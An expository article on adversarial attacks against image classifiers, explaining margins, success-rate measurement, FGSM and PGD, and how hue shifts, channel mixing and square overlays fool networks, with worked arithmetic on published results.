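# Colour changes and square overlays as attacks on image classifiers

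## How a classifier turns pixels into a label, and what counts as fooling it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital picture one label from a fixed list, such as "red fox" or "school bus". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, called weights, come from training on labelled photographs. The best are very accurate on ordinary test photographs, but researchers have known since 2013 that someone can alter a picture so that a person still recognises the object at once while the network returns a wrong label. Such a picture is usually called an adversarial example, and a procedure for producing one is called an attack.

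Much of the research concerns attacks that compute which small change to each pixel most disrupts the classification. Cruder changes can also fool a network, such as adding blue to the whole photograph, mixing its colour channels, or pasting a black square over one corner. These changes require no knowledge of the network's internals. Each works on some images and fails on others, and explaining why requires following the arithmetic that turns pixels into a label.

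### From pixel values to a margin

A colour photograph reaches the network as an array of numbers. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full). In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) write an image of h by w pixels as a list of 3hw values, which is 150,528 values at the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels. They point out that networks act on these raw values, without converting them to hue and saturation. A change of hue therefore affects the network only through the red, green and blue values it alters.

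The network uses this list to compute one score per class, called a logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The label is the class with the highest probability. The softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so the label can be found from the logits alone.

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. With z for the scores and y for the correct class,

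M(x) = z_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of z_j(x).

Suppose a photograph of a red fox gets a score of 9.1 for "red fox", 7.4 for "kit fox" and 3.0 for "coyote", with every other class lower. The margin is 9.1 − 7.4 = 1.7. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so the network gives "red fox" e^1.7, or about 5.5, times the probability of "kit fox". When the margin is negative, the label is wrong. Whether an exact tie counts as an error is a matter of convention, and Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) count it as one in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*.

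Margins from two different networks are hard to compare, because doubling all of a network's scores would double every margin without changing any label. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced the widely used AutoAttack test suite, corrects for this by dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For the fox, this gives 1.7 / 6.1, or 0.28, and doubling the scores would not change the result.

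### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassifies after the change. Images that were misclassified from the start are left out. If a network labels 80 of 100 photographs correctly, and a colour change makes it mislabel 24 of those 80, the attack success rate is 24 / 80, or 30%. Suppose the same change happens to correct 4 of the other 20 photographs, leaving 16 wrong. Counting every wrong label after the attack would then give 24 + 16 = 40 of 100, or 40%. That method includes errors the network was already making, so even an attack that had no effect would score 20%.

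A second shortcut, using the relative drop in accuracy, errs in the opposite direction. In the example, accuracy fell from 80% to 60%, a relative drop of 25%. The true success rate was 30%, but the four lucky corrections offset four of the successes. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found that the relative drop understated the true success rate by an average of 3.09 percentage points across 36 models and 19 attacks. An error of that size is acceptable when ranking models but too large when comparing two attacks that are only a couple of points apart.

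Counting only correctly classified images can make it harder to compare models. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) notes that two models can start from the same list of images and still have different sets of correctly classified ones. The more accurate model's count may include hard images that it classifies correctly by a thin margin and the weaker model gets wrong. The attack's success rate against the more accurate model can then be higher for reasons that have little to do with the attack.

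Changing an image can also put its correct label in doubt. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives three definitions of an adversarial example. The network may give the altered image a label that differs from the one it gave the original, a label that is wrong for the original, or a label that is wrong for the altered image. The three definitions nearly always agree when the change is small and the network labelled the original correctly. Large colour changes can make them disagree. For example, a hue shift can turn a lemon into something many people would call a lime. If the network changes its label from "lemon" to "lime", the image is adversarial under the first two definitions but not the third.

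The success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Each try, meaning one run of the model on one candidate image, is called a query. Suppose a random colour change fools a network on 10% of images, and the attacker can try 20 random changes per image and keep any that works. If every image had the same 10% chance on each independent try, the success rate would rise to 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If every change fooled the network on the same 10% of images, the rate would stay at 10%. Real images fall somewhere between these extremes, so converting between the rate for one fixed or random change and the rate for the best of many tries requires knowing how the failures are spread across the images.

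### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so it only needs some wrong class to score higher than the correct one. A targeted attack succeeds only with a particular wrong label, so that class must score higher than every other. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an untargeted attacker who wants a cat labelled as anything else and a targeted attacker who wants it labelled "dog". Carlini and Wagner observe that running a targeted attack once for each wrong label and keeping the result closest to the original image gives an untargeted attack.

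Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that making a classifier output a particular wrong label takes only modestly more distortion than making it output any wrong label, and that the extra distortion shrinks as images get larger. They studied perturbations that can change each pixel separately. The result probably does not apply to a hue shift, where the attacker can adjust only one number, the angle, and so has little control over which label the classifier outputs.

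Attackers also differ in what they know. With white-box access, they have the network's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how much each score would change if a pixel value rose slightly. With black-box access, they can only submit images and read the response. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides black-box attacks by the feedback available. Some use the scores, so the attacker can see the margin shrink while the label stays the same. Others use only the label. In a third kind, the attacker builds a substitute network and uses gradients to attack it, in the hope that the result also fools the original.

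A change fixed in advance, such as "add 0.2 to red", requires no queries before the attacker submits the image. But Gilmer and colleagues point out that any procedure that doesn't depend on the particular model produces a stable population of altered images, so a defender can collect samples and train on them.

The last difference lies in how large a change the rules allow. Most of the literature limits the distance between the original and the altered image, and three measures of distance are common. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change, and L0, as Carlini and Wagner use it, is the number of pixels altered. The measures rank the same changes very differently, as some arithmetic for a 224 by 224 image shows:

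| Change | L∞ | L2 | L0 (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moved up or down by 8/255 | 0.03 | 12.2 | 50,176 |
| Red raised by 0.2 everywhere | 0.20 | 44.8 | 50,176 |
| Black 50 × 50 square over mid-grey | 0.50 | 43.3 | 2,500 |

A person would barely notice the first change but would easily see the red shift and the black square. Those two look nothing alike, although they have almost the same Euclidean length. A limit that keeps per-pixel changes invisible, such as 8/255, rules out both.

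Whether it matters that people can see the change depends on the situation. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish changes that nobody could detect from changes that preserve the content but may be noticeable. Their example of the second kind is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want to watch the fight, so they will tolerate cropping or other obvious alterations as long as they can follow it. Strong colour changes and plain squares are also of the second kind, because the object stays recognisable but anyone can see that the picture has been altered.

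Researchers call many such images "unrestricted adversarial examples". *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image that human judges unanimously agreed clearly showed a bird or clearly showed a bicycle. A defending model lost if it confidently gave the wrong label, but it could abstain. The contest set no limit on distance from an original image and did not require attackers to start from one.

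Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, give a narrower and more formal definition. It starts from an image with exactly one correct label, which the model assigns; otherwise an attacker could leave the image alone and claim a success. The attacker then applies a transformation that no pixel-distance limit defines. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

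1. People most often give the altered image the same label as the original.
2. The model gives it a different label.
3. People's average rating of how modified it looks differs from that for original images by no more than a set tolerance.

A black square on a fox's flank can easily meet the first two conditions but will almost certainly fail the third. It therefore falls outside the formal definition and counts as unrestricted in the sense of Brown and colleagues. Much the same is true of strong colour changes, and people noticed even the subtler colour attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested. It seems best to measure noticeability separately, since the network's error is the same whether or not people notice the change.

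### The first-order account

A linear approximation, which goes back to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), explains much of what these changes do. The paper starts with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. Changing the input by η changes the output by w·η, the sum of each weight times the change to its input value. If every value moves by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the output grows by ε times the number of values times the average size of a weight. This increase grows with the number of pixels, even though the L∞ distance stays at ε.

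A neural network is not linear, but near a given image its margin behaves roughly as if it were. Write g for the gradient of the margin, one number per pixel and channel, and D for the change to the image. Then

M(x + D) ≈ M(x) + g·D,

and the label flips when g·D is negative and larger in size than the original margin. An image can therefore be fragile because its margin is thin or because its gradient happens to line up with the change.

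For a uniform shift, which adds the same amount s to one channel at every pixel, the dot product reduces to

g·D = s × (sum of that channel's gradients over all pixels).

The effect of a uniform colour shift depends only on the sum of the gradients. Suppose the green gradients of an image all have size 0.001, some positive and some negative, at 50,176 pixels. An attacker who could choose the direction of a 0.1 change separately for each pixel could lower the margin by about 5.0. A uniform shift of 0.1 has less effect because the positive and negative gradients partly cancel. If the signs are random, the shift typically changes the margin by about 0.02. If 70% of the gradients are positive, lowering green by 0.1 reduces the margin by about 2.0, which is enough to change the label of the fox image, whose margin is 1.7. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point about random noise with an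 average of zero, which often has essentially no effect because its expected dot product with any fixed set of weights is zero.

Channel mixing follows the same pattern with more terms. If the new value of channel c is a weighted sum of the old channels k, with weights A(c,k), then

g·D = sum over c and k of (A(c,k) − I(c,k)) × (sum over pixels of gradient in c times old value in k),

where I(c,k) is 1 when c and k are the same channel and 0 otherwise. Nine sums per image settle the outcome, and they depend on the image's colours as well as on the gradients.

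For a plain square,

g·D = sum over covered pixels and channels of gradient × (fill colour − old colour).

A pixel that matches the square's fill colour contributes nothing, so a grey square on a wall of the same grey has no effect. Elsewhere, the effect depends on what the square covers and how strongly the margin responds to those pixels.

All these formulas use the gradient at the original image, so they become less accurate as the change grows. The exact change in the margin is the average of g·D along the straight path from the original image to the changed one, and g can vary along that path. Painting black over white changes values by 1.0, about thirty times the 8/255 in the table. The ends of the scale also limit colour shifts. A red value of 0.95 cannot rise by 0.2, so the actual D is smaller than the formula assumes.

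The margin has kinks because the strongest rival can change from one class to another. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) gives an example with one input value and three classes whose scores are linear in that value. Only one rival can overtake the correct class within the allowed range, at the lower end. In the upper half, the other rival is the strongest, and the margin shrinks towards the upper end. An attacker who starts in that half and follows the slope therefore ends up at the upper end, where the label is still correct.

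The linear picture is only approximate, even for small changes. Many networks are piecewise linear, with flat facets that meet at creases. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version usually lie on different facets, with more creases along the gradient-based direction than along a random one. The paper takes this to refute the assumption behind the linear explanation. The finding does refute the literal claim that the network is linear between the two images, but the approximation can still predict the sign and rough size of an effect if neighbouring facets slope in similar directions. This may be why attacks built on the approximation succeed as often as they do.

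### FGSM and PGD

The best-known gradient-based attack applies the linear account directly. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the gradient of the training loss J with respect to the image and takes one step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of J).

The loss is normally cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the full ε. This is the best possible step under an L∞ limit if the model is truly linear.

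Raising this loss is closely related to lowering the margin M. When one rival class dominates, the loss is log(1 + e^−M), which rises exactly when M falls, so the FGSM step is the same as a step against the sign of g. When several rivals have similar scores, the two directions can differ. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired label and takes a step that lowers it. Both kinds of attack take one forward pass through the network and one backward pass for the gradient. Carlini and Wagner stress that the method is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that works.

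Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step with a smaller size α and computes a fresh gradient each time:

x(t+1) = Proj( x(t) + α × sign(gradient of J at x(t)) ).

The projection, Proj, keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and inside the valid range from 0 to 1. Sun and colleagues write it as two clips, applied in that order. With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, a value that the gradient keeps pushing up from 0.50 goes to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, then stays there. A value that starts at 0.98 stops at 1.00, the top of the valid range. If the gradient at a pixel changes sign between steps, the pixel's value moves back the other way, which is how PGD handles a curved margin where a single FGSM step overshoots.

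PGD usually starts from a random point inside the allowed range, and attackers often repeat the run from several such points, which helps with traps like the one in the three-class example. Forty steps take about forty times as much computation as FGSM. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as arguably the most widely used attack of its kind and much more effective than FGSM, especially against models trained to resist attacks.

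A failed PGD run proves little about whether the network is safe on that image. Le and colleagues cite a result that maximising cross-entropy within the allowed limit need not produce a wrong label, even when one exists within that limit. Any kind of attack can show that a network is fragile on an image, but showing that it is safe takes a mathematical proof over the whole allowed range.

PGD can also make visible changes. If the attacker sets ε to 1 and updates only the pixels inside one square, PGD produces a textured patch. For a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, it uses the gradient to set 7,500 separate values, whereas a square of a single colour needs only three, one for each colour channel.

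## Changing the colour channels of the whole image

An attacker who recolours a whole photograph by one rule has few numbers to choose. A hue shift has one, the angle, and a full remix of the three colour channels has nine. The attacker can therefore search by random guessing, which requires only the classifier's predicted label, not its gradients or scores. The basic procedures date from 2018 for hue shifts and 2020 for channel mixing. On the same test images and the same type of network, the hue experiment reduced accuracy to 5.7%, while the mixing experiment reduced it only to about 76%. Most of that gap comes from the difference in the number of guesses per image.

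### Hue and saturation shifts

People name objects by their shape more than by their colour. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, reasoned that a classifier with the same habit should keep its label when an object changes colour. To test this, they rewrote each pixel as a hue, a saturation and a value instead of red, green and blue. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, which runs from red through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red. Saturation is colourfulness, with 0 for grey and 1 for the strongest version of the colour. Value is simply the largest of the pixel's red, green and blue numbers. The change is then

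H′ = (H + δH) mod 1

S′ = S + δS, cut off at 0 and 1

V′ = V,

with the same δH and δS at every pixel. Hue runs from 0 to 1 for a full turn, and "mod 1" brings a hue that passes red back to the start of the scale.

An orange-brown pixel with red 200, green 100 and blue 50, on a scale of 0 to 255, has a hue of 20 degrees, a saturation of (200 − 50) / 200 = 0.75 and a value of 200. Rotating the hue by 120 degrees takes it to 140 degrees and turns the pixel green, (50, 200, 100). This rotation moves each of the three numbers to the next channel, so it is also a channel mixing whose weights are all 0 or 1. At most other angles, the result depends on which of the pixel's channels is largest, and no single set of weights describes it for every pixel.

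The value is still 200 after the 120-degree rotation from (200, 100, 50) to (50, 200, 100), but the pixel looks lighter because the eye is more sensitive to green than to red, and much less sensitive to blue. The usual greyscale formula, 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue, gives 124 before the rotation and 144 after it. A rotation of 240 degrees gives (100, 50, 200), with a greyscale level of 82. Rotating the hue can therefore change the pattern of light and dark, so Hosseini and Poovendran are only partly right to treat value as the part of the image that holds the object's structure, separate from its colour. For example, a pure red of 200 next to a pure green of 200 has greyscale levels of 60 and 117. After a 120-degree rotation the red is green and the green is blue, with levels of 117 and 23, so the darker side of the edge has become the lighter one. A wrong label after a hue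 shift may be partly due to this change in light and dark as well as to the change in colours.

Saturation shifts can also change how light a pixel looks. Lowering the saturation of the orange-brown pixel by 0.25 gives (200, 133, 100), and lowering it to zero gives (200, 200, 200), a far lighter grey than the (124, 124, 124) produced by an ordinary greyscale conversion. A grey pixel has no hue to rotate, which is one reason why some images resist hue shifts, but raising its saturation does colour it. Software usually stores the hue of grey as 0, so all the grey areas take on the same hue, at angle δH.

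For each image, Hosseini and Poovendran tried up to 1,000 random shifts and stopped at the first one that changed the label. Each try drew its hue shift from the whole colour wheel. On try i, counting from 0, the saturation shift lay between −i/1000 and i/1000, so the first try changed only the hue, and around the 500th the saturation could move by up to half its scale. Widening the range gradually was meant to find a shift that worked before the picture turned garish or washed out. However, Shamsabadi (2020) remarks in *ColorFool* that even small shifts of this kind can produce unnatural colours.

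The test images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and the main target was VGG16, an older 16-layer network. VGG16's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 5.7%, an attack success rate of about 94%. The first try, a single random hue rotation, fooled the network on more than 14% of images. The accuracy of a second network, trained to resist small per-pixel attacks, fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, so this training gave almost no protection against the colour changes.

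The targeted version of the attack succeeded in 35.4% of cases. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine possible wrong labels, so the attack could produce about three of them on average. This limited control over the label is as expected of an attack with so few adjustable numbers.

Rotating an image's hues can lower a classifier's accuracy even when the angle isn't chosen to cause errors. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) rotated the hues of the validation photographs of ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, in fixed steps of 36 degrees. An ordinary ResNet-34 network scored 73.9% on the unaltered photographs and averaged 61.8% over ten angles. One of the ten was zero, and without it the average is about 60.5%. Longer training with a more modern recipe raised the scores only to 75.9% unaltered and 64.0% rotated.

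Kihara and colleagues also converted the photographs to greyscale, and the first network scored 62.45%. This was a drop of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 13 when the colours were wrong. The simplest reading is that a fixed rotation lowers the score mainly by removing the right colour, and that the misleading new colour adds only a little to the drop. These are averages, though, and the network may not fail on the same photographs in both cases. Its dependence on colour starts early, as many of the filter responses that Kihara and colleagues plotted from its first layers changed strongly when the hue rotated.

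### Mixing the channels

A hue shift leaves grey areas alone and keeps each pixel's largest number fixed. Channel mixing does neither. Kantipudi, Dubey and Chakraborty (2020), in *Color Channel Perturbation Attacks for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks*, computed each new channel from all three old ones:

R′ = s × (α₁R + α₂G + α₃B) / 3 + b

G′ = s × (β₁R + β₂G + β₃B) / 3 + b

B′ = s × (γ₁R + γ₂G + γ₃B) / 3 + b

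Each of the nine weights is a random number between 0 and 1 that stays the same at every pixel of an image. The scale s and the bias b are fixed numbers chosen to make the results look pleasant.

With s = 2, b = 0 and the weights (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), (0.2, 0.8, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.7), the orange-brown pixel becomes

R′ = 2 × (180 + 10 + 10) / 3 ≈ 133

G′ = 2 × (40 + 80 + 20) / 3 ≈ 93

B′ = 2 × (100 + 30 + 35) / 3 = 110,

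a dull mauve. The gap between its largest and smallest channel has shrunk from 150 to 40. Some shrinkage of this sort is typical, because every new channel is a blend of the same three old ones with positive weights, and blends of the same ingredients resemble each other.

Averaged over many draws, the colour disappears altogether. Each weight is 0.5 on average, so each new channel is on average

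(s / 2) × (R + G + B) / 3 + b,

which is the same for red, green and blue. In other words, the expected result is a grey image. With s = 2 and b = 0, the grey level is the plain mean of the three channels, 117 for the example pixel. Any single draw scatters around that grey, with a standard deviation of about 44 per channel for this pixel, and the scatter appears as a tint over the whole picture. White walls and grey roads take the tint too, so a photograph with hardly any colour in it isn't safe from mixing in the way it is from a hue rotation.

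Kantipudi and colleagues tested two versions of the attack, one that applied a single drawn set of nine weights to every test image and one that drew new weights for each image. They repeated both versions 30 times on three collections: CIFAR-10, the larger photographs of Caltech256 (257 classes) and the 64 by 64 pixel photographs of TinyImageNet (200 classes). Within each run, they tried only one set of weights on each image. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

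| Images and network | Unaltered | One weight set for all images: mean (lowest to highest) | New weights for each image: mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 93.58 | 76.49 (53.59 to 88.31) | 75.92 ± 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet56 | 91.44 | 78.38 (59.99 to 88.55) | 77.58 ± 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 92.72 | 60.23 (37.77 to 77.95) | 56.46 ± 0.35 |
| Caltech256, VGG19 | 50.42 | 28.76 (16.14 to 40.55) | 28.01 ± 0.36 |
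| Caltech256, ResNet18 | 66.73 | 38.01 (14.77 to 51.70) | 41.58 ± 0.43 |
| Caltech256, DenseNet121 | 64.83 | 38.10 (26.73 to 49.32) | 38.56 ± 2.25 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG16 | 42.55 | 13.31 (3.34 to 20.26) | 14.07 ± 0.29 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet101 | 59.19 | 26.09 (12.95 to 33.54) | 26.72 ± 0.29 |
| TinyImageNet, DenseNet121 | 62.52 | 30.55 (18.26 to 37.86) | 31.09 ± 0.25 |

The means of the two versions nearly agree because both estimate the same quantity, the chance that the network correctly classifies a random image mixed with a random set of weights. The spreads differ because of how many sets go into one run. When a run applies a single set to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the result depends on how harsh that set is, and VGG16's accuracy can range from 54% to 88%. With new weights for each image, one run contains 10,000 separate draws, and the harsh and mild ones average out. The remaining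 differences between the means are about as large as chance would produce. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the two means are 0.6 points apart, while an average over 30 single sets is uncertain by about 1.7 points. The figures for per-image weights are therefore the better measure of the average effect of mixing on a network, since a single run with one weight set gives a poor estimate of it.

Two entries for DenseNet121 look wrong. On TinyImageNet, the paper gives 29.23% as the highest accuracy in the per-image version, below the mean of 31.09%. The individual runs it lists are close to 31%, so the maximum is probably a misprint. On Caltech256, the standard deviation is 2.25 points, but drawing weights independently for each of roughly 6,100 test images can't produce more than about 0.6, so something else must have varied between those runs.

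### How much of the drop is colour

Kantipudi and colleagues set s = 2 and b = 0 for CIFAR-10, and s = 1 and b = 30 for Caltech256 and TinyImageNet. With the second setting, the expected grey level is half the pixel's mean, plus 30. Black becomes 30 and white becomes about 158, which halves the range between them. With the same nine weights as before, the example pixel becomes about (97, 77, 85). On average, the altered photographs in these two collections lose half their contrast as well as their colour, so the larger drops there can't be attributed to colour alone.

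This matters for the paper's headline figure, a 41% reduction in average accuracy, which matches the average of the nine relative drops in the version with one set of weights for all images. The three CIFAR-10 networks lost 23% of their accuracy on average. The other six lost 51%, and all six were tested on images with halved contrast. Other differences would also make these six easier to fool. Caltech256 and TinyImageNet have at least 20 times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and the networks were much less accurate on them before the attack, so many of the correct labels probably scored only slightly higher than the next most likely label.

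None of the reported test sets contains images with the original colours, half the contrast and 30 added, although measuring accuracy on such images would be simple. Nor does any contain ordinary greyscale versions, which would make it possible to separate the loss of the original colours from the effect of the random tint.

Evidence from elsewhere suggests that contrast matters less than hue, at least for recent models. Zimmerli and colleagues applied one random change to each ImageNet photograph, with no second tries. They took hue shifts from the whole colour wheel, and for saturation and contrast they multiplied by a random factor between 0.1 and 1.9. Four of the models for which they list separate results are CLIP models, which match pictures to written descriptions, and two are BEiTv2 models, which learn first from partly hidden images and then from labels. Over these six, the attack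 success rates were:

| Random change | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 7.7% | 16.1% |
| Brightness | 5.5% | 15.0% |
| Contrast | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| Saturation | 1.1% | 4.1% |

Only about a fifth of the contrast draws cut the contrast by half or more, so always halving it would fool the models more often than the contrast row shows. Even if every success in that row came from those draws, cutting the contrast by half or more would have fooled the weakest of the six models on about 27% of images. The six models are also far larger than the ones Kantipudi and colleagues tested, and small networks may well be less accurate on low-contrast, dim pictures.

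The CIFAR-10 results are weak evidence that they do. With s = 2 the contrast is unchanged on average, but it varies from draw to draw, by roughly a fifth for a grey picture. The training of VGG16 and ResNet56 included a step that rescales every image to the same mean and spread. If that step also ran at test time, as it normally should, it cancelled most of this variation. The description of DenseNet121's training mentions no such step, and DenseNet121 lost 32 to 36 points, while the other two lost 13 to 18. The networks also differ in design and in the rest of their training, so the gap may have other causes. For example, ResNet56, which lost the least, was trained with random channel shifts. Adding mixed images to the training set brought all three networks back to about 89% or more.

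### One random change and the best of a thousand

VGG16 on CIFAR-10 was tested in both the hue and mixing experiments, with almost the same starting accuracy, so the two attacks can be compared. One random hue rotation fooled it on a little over 14% of images, which would leave an accuracy of about 80%. One random mixing left 76%. On a single draw, the two attacks are close in strength, and mixing is if anything stronger. The 5.7% accuracy in the hue experiment was reached after up to 1,000 draws per image.

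A thousand random draws can find even very rare failures. If a random colour change causes an image to be misclassified 1% of the time, 1,000 draws will almost always find a change that does so. At 0.1%, they still find one 63% of the time. Suppose a network mislabels a photograph only when the hue shift lands inside a single one-degree window. Each draw has a 1 in 360 chance of landing there, so 1,000 draws will find the window about 94% of the time. The success rate of a single draw therefore measures how common the bad colours are for an image, while 1,000 draws come close to testing whether any exist. A single draw samples the margin at one random colour, and the full search looks for the lowest margin over all colours.

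The hue results also show that images differ greatly in how fragile they are. After 1,000 tries, 5.7% of the test images still had the correct label. If every image had had the same 14% chance of being misclassified on every try, the attack would have reached a 94% success rate after 19 tries, and almost no image would have kept its label through all 1,000. The tries weren't identical, but this strengthens the conclusion, because the saturation shifts grew as the search went on and the remaining images kept their labels through hundreds of strong ones.

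Kantipudi and colleagues did not report a best-of-many result, but the small spread of the per-image runs allows a rough estimate of what a second draw would do. If every image had the same 24% chance of failing, VGG16's accuracy would vary by about 0.43 points from run to run. The actual figure, 0.29, is smaller because many images nearly always survive and others nearly always fail, and neither kind adds much randomness. With p for an image's chance of keeping its correct label on one draw, the accuracy after two draws is the average of p², which equals

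average of p − average of p(1 − p).

The average of p is 0.759. The average of p(1 − p) is the number of test images times the variance of the accuracy between runs, or 10,000 × 0.0029² ≈ 0.084. Two draws per image would therefore leave an accuracy of about 67%, give or take a few points because 30 runs give only a rough estimate of the variance. If every image were equally fragile, two draws would leave 58%.

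An attacker who tried all 30 weight sets from the single-set runs on each image would reduce VGG16's accuracy to at most 53.59%. That is the accuracy under the most damaging set alone, and any image classified correctly under all 30 sets must also be classified correctly under that one. The attacker could instead apply only the most damaging set to every image and reduce accuracy to 53.59%. Finding that set requires a batch of labelled photographs and many queries, but the attacker can then use it on new images without any search.

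## How an image's colours decide whether a colour change works

Randomly mixing the colour channels fools VGG16 nearly every time on some CIFAR-10 photographs and almost never on others. The difference depends partly on the photograph, because the same mixing changes a vivid pixel much more than a pale one, and partly on how much the network relies on the colours that changed. The size of the colour change can be calculated, but the network's reliance on those colours has to be measured by experiment, and most measurements so far cover whole classes or collections of images.

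### How far the same rule moves different pixels

Two numbers describe most of what matters about a pixel. The first, m, is the mean of its red, green and blue values, and the second, C, is their standard deviation. A grey pixel has C = 0. The orange-brown pixel (200, 100, 50) has m = 117 and C = 62.

Rotating the hue by 120 degrees moves each channel's value to the next channel, and the root-mean-square change per channel is √3 × C. At other angles the formula is more complicated, but every channel stays between the pixel's old minimum and maximum, so no value can change by more than the difference between them. Multiplying the saturation by k, while keeping the pixel's largest channel value V fixed, changes each channel by (1 − k) × (V − old value). Both operations leave grey pixels unchanged.

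Channel mixing usually tints it. Each new channel of a grey pixel at level 100 is 100 × s / 3 times the sum of that channel's three weights, plus b. With s = 2, b = 0 and the rows (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), (0.2, 0.8, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.7), the sums are 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5, and the pixel becomes about (80, 93, 100), a dull blue. It would stay grey only if all three sums were equal. Averaged over random weights between 0 and 1, with the same s and b, the mean squared change per channel is

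(m² + 10C²) / 9,

so a grey pixel typically moves by a third of its own brightness, and a colourful pixel of the same brightness moves further.

The table shows the root-mean-square change per channel, on a scale of 0 to 255, for four changes applied to each of four pixels. The mixing column averages over random weights and ignores clipping.

| Pixel | Hue rotated by 120° | Saturation halved | Saturation plus 0.25 | Channels mixed |
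|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey (117, 117, 117) | 0 | 0 | 24 | 39 |
| Pale brown (127, 117, 107) | 14 | 6 | 20 | 40 |
| Orange-brown (200, 100, 50) | 108 | 52 | 35 | 76 |
| Very dark brown (20, 10, 5) | 11 | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Adding 0.25 to the saturation of the grey pixel gives (117, 88, 88), a dusty red, if the hue doesn't rotate as well. This kind of shift can give very different colours to almost-grey pixels that look the same. For example, (101, 100, 100) is very slightly red and (100, 100, 101) very slightly blue, but no viewer would notice the difference. Adding 0.3 to the saturation turns them into about (101, 70, 70) and (70, 70, 101). Camera noise and image compression create many such tiny differences, so an additive shift can cover a grey wall with coloured speckle. Multiplying the saturation by 1.5 would change both pixels by less than one level.

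### Clipping

The ends of the scale limit some colour changes more than others. A hue rotation never clips, because it keeps every value within the pixel's original range. An additive saturation shift stops at 0 and 1, so the orange-brown pixel, with a saturation of 0.75, can gain at most 0.25, and a grey pixel can't lose any. Mixing with s = 2 and b = 0 pushes a channel of a white pixel past 255 whenever the weights in that channel's row sum to more than 1.5, which happens half the time. If the software clips those values to 255, a white pixel stays white in one draw out of eight and darkens in at least one channel in the rest. A black pixel stays black whatever the weights, unless b brightens it.

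Clipping makes the change smaller but can also erase detail. Suppose the red values on a sunlit petal run evenly from 210 to 250. Adding 51, which is 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1, pushes them all past the limit, so they are all clipped to 255 and the red channel loses its texture. The values rise by only 25 levels on average, about half the intended shift. Lowering green by 51 has the same effect on shaded leaves with green values between 5 and 45. A uniform shift may therefore fail to fool a classifier on a very bright or very dark photograph because the values change little, or succeed because the texture disappears.

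### What each colour statistic predicts

Several statistics summarise the colours of a whole image. The channel means and variances describe the average level of red, green and blue and how widely each varies from pixel to pixel. The correlation between two channels measures how closely they rise and fall together, and a value of 1 means they do so perfectly. Two other statistics are the mean saturation over all pixels and the share of pixels that are nearly grey, meaning that their largest and smallest channel values differ by no more than a chosen limit, such as 10 levels out of 255.

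The means, variances and correlation together give the exact size of a channel swap. If green values replace red ones, the mean squared change in the red channel is

(μ_R − μ_G)² + σ_R² + σ_G² − 2ρσ_Rσ_G,

where μ is a channel's mean, σ its standard deviation and ρ the correlation between the two. Take means of 120 and 110 and a standard deviation of 60 in both channels. With a correlation of 0.95, the root-mean-square change is 21 levels. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 61. A hue rotation of 120 or 240 degrees replaces every channel with another one, so the formula applies to each channel in turn.

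For a uniform shift, the channel means are useful mainly for predicting clipping. For mixing, the image's overall brightness determines the size of the tint, and differences between the channels add to it.

Mean saturation is an unreliable predictor of how much a hue rotation changes an image, because saturation is a ratio. The nearly black pixel (4, 2, 1) is as saturated as the orange-brown one, but a hue rotation can't change any of its values by more than 3 levels. A night scene can therefore have a high mean saturation and hardly change. The average gap between each pixel's largest and smallest channel values is a better predictor.

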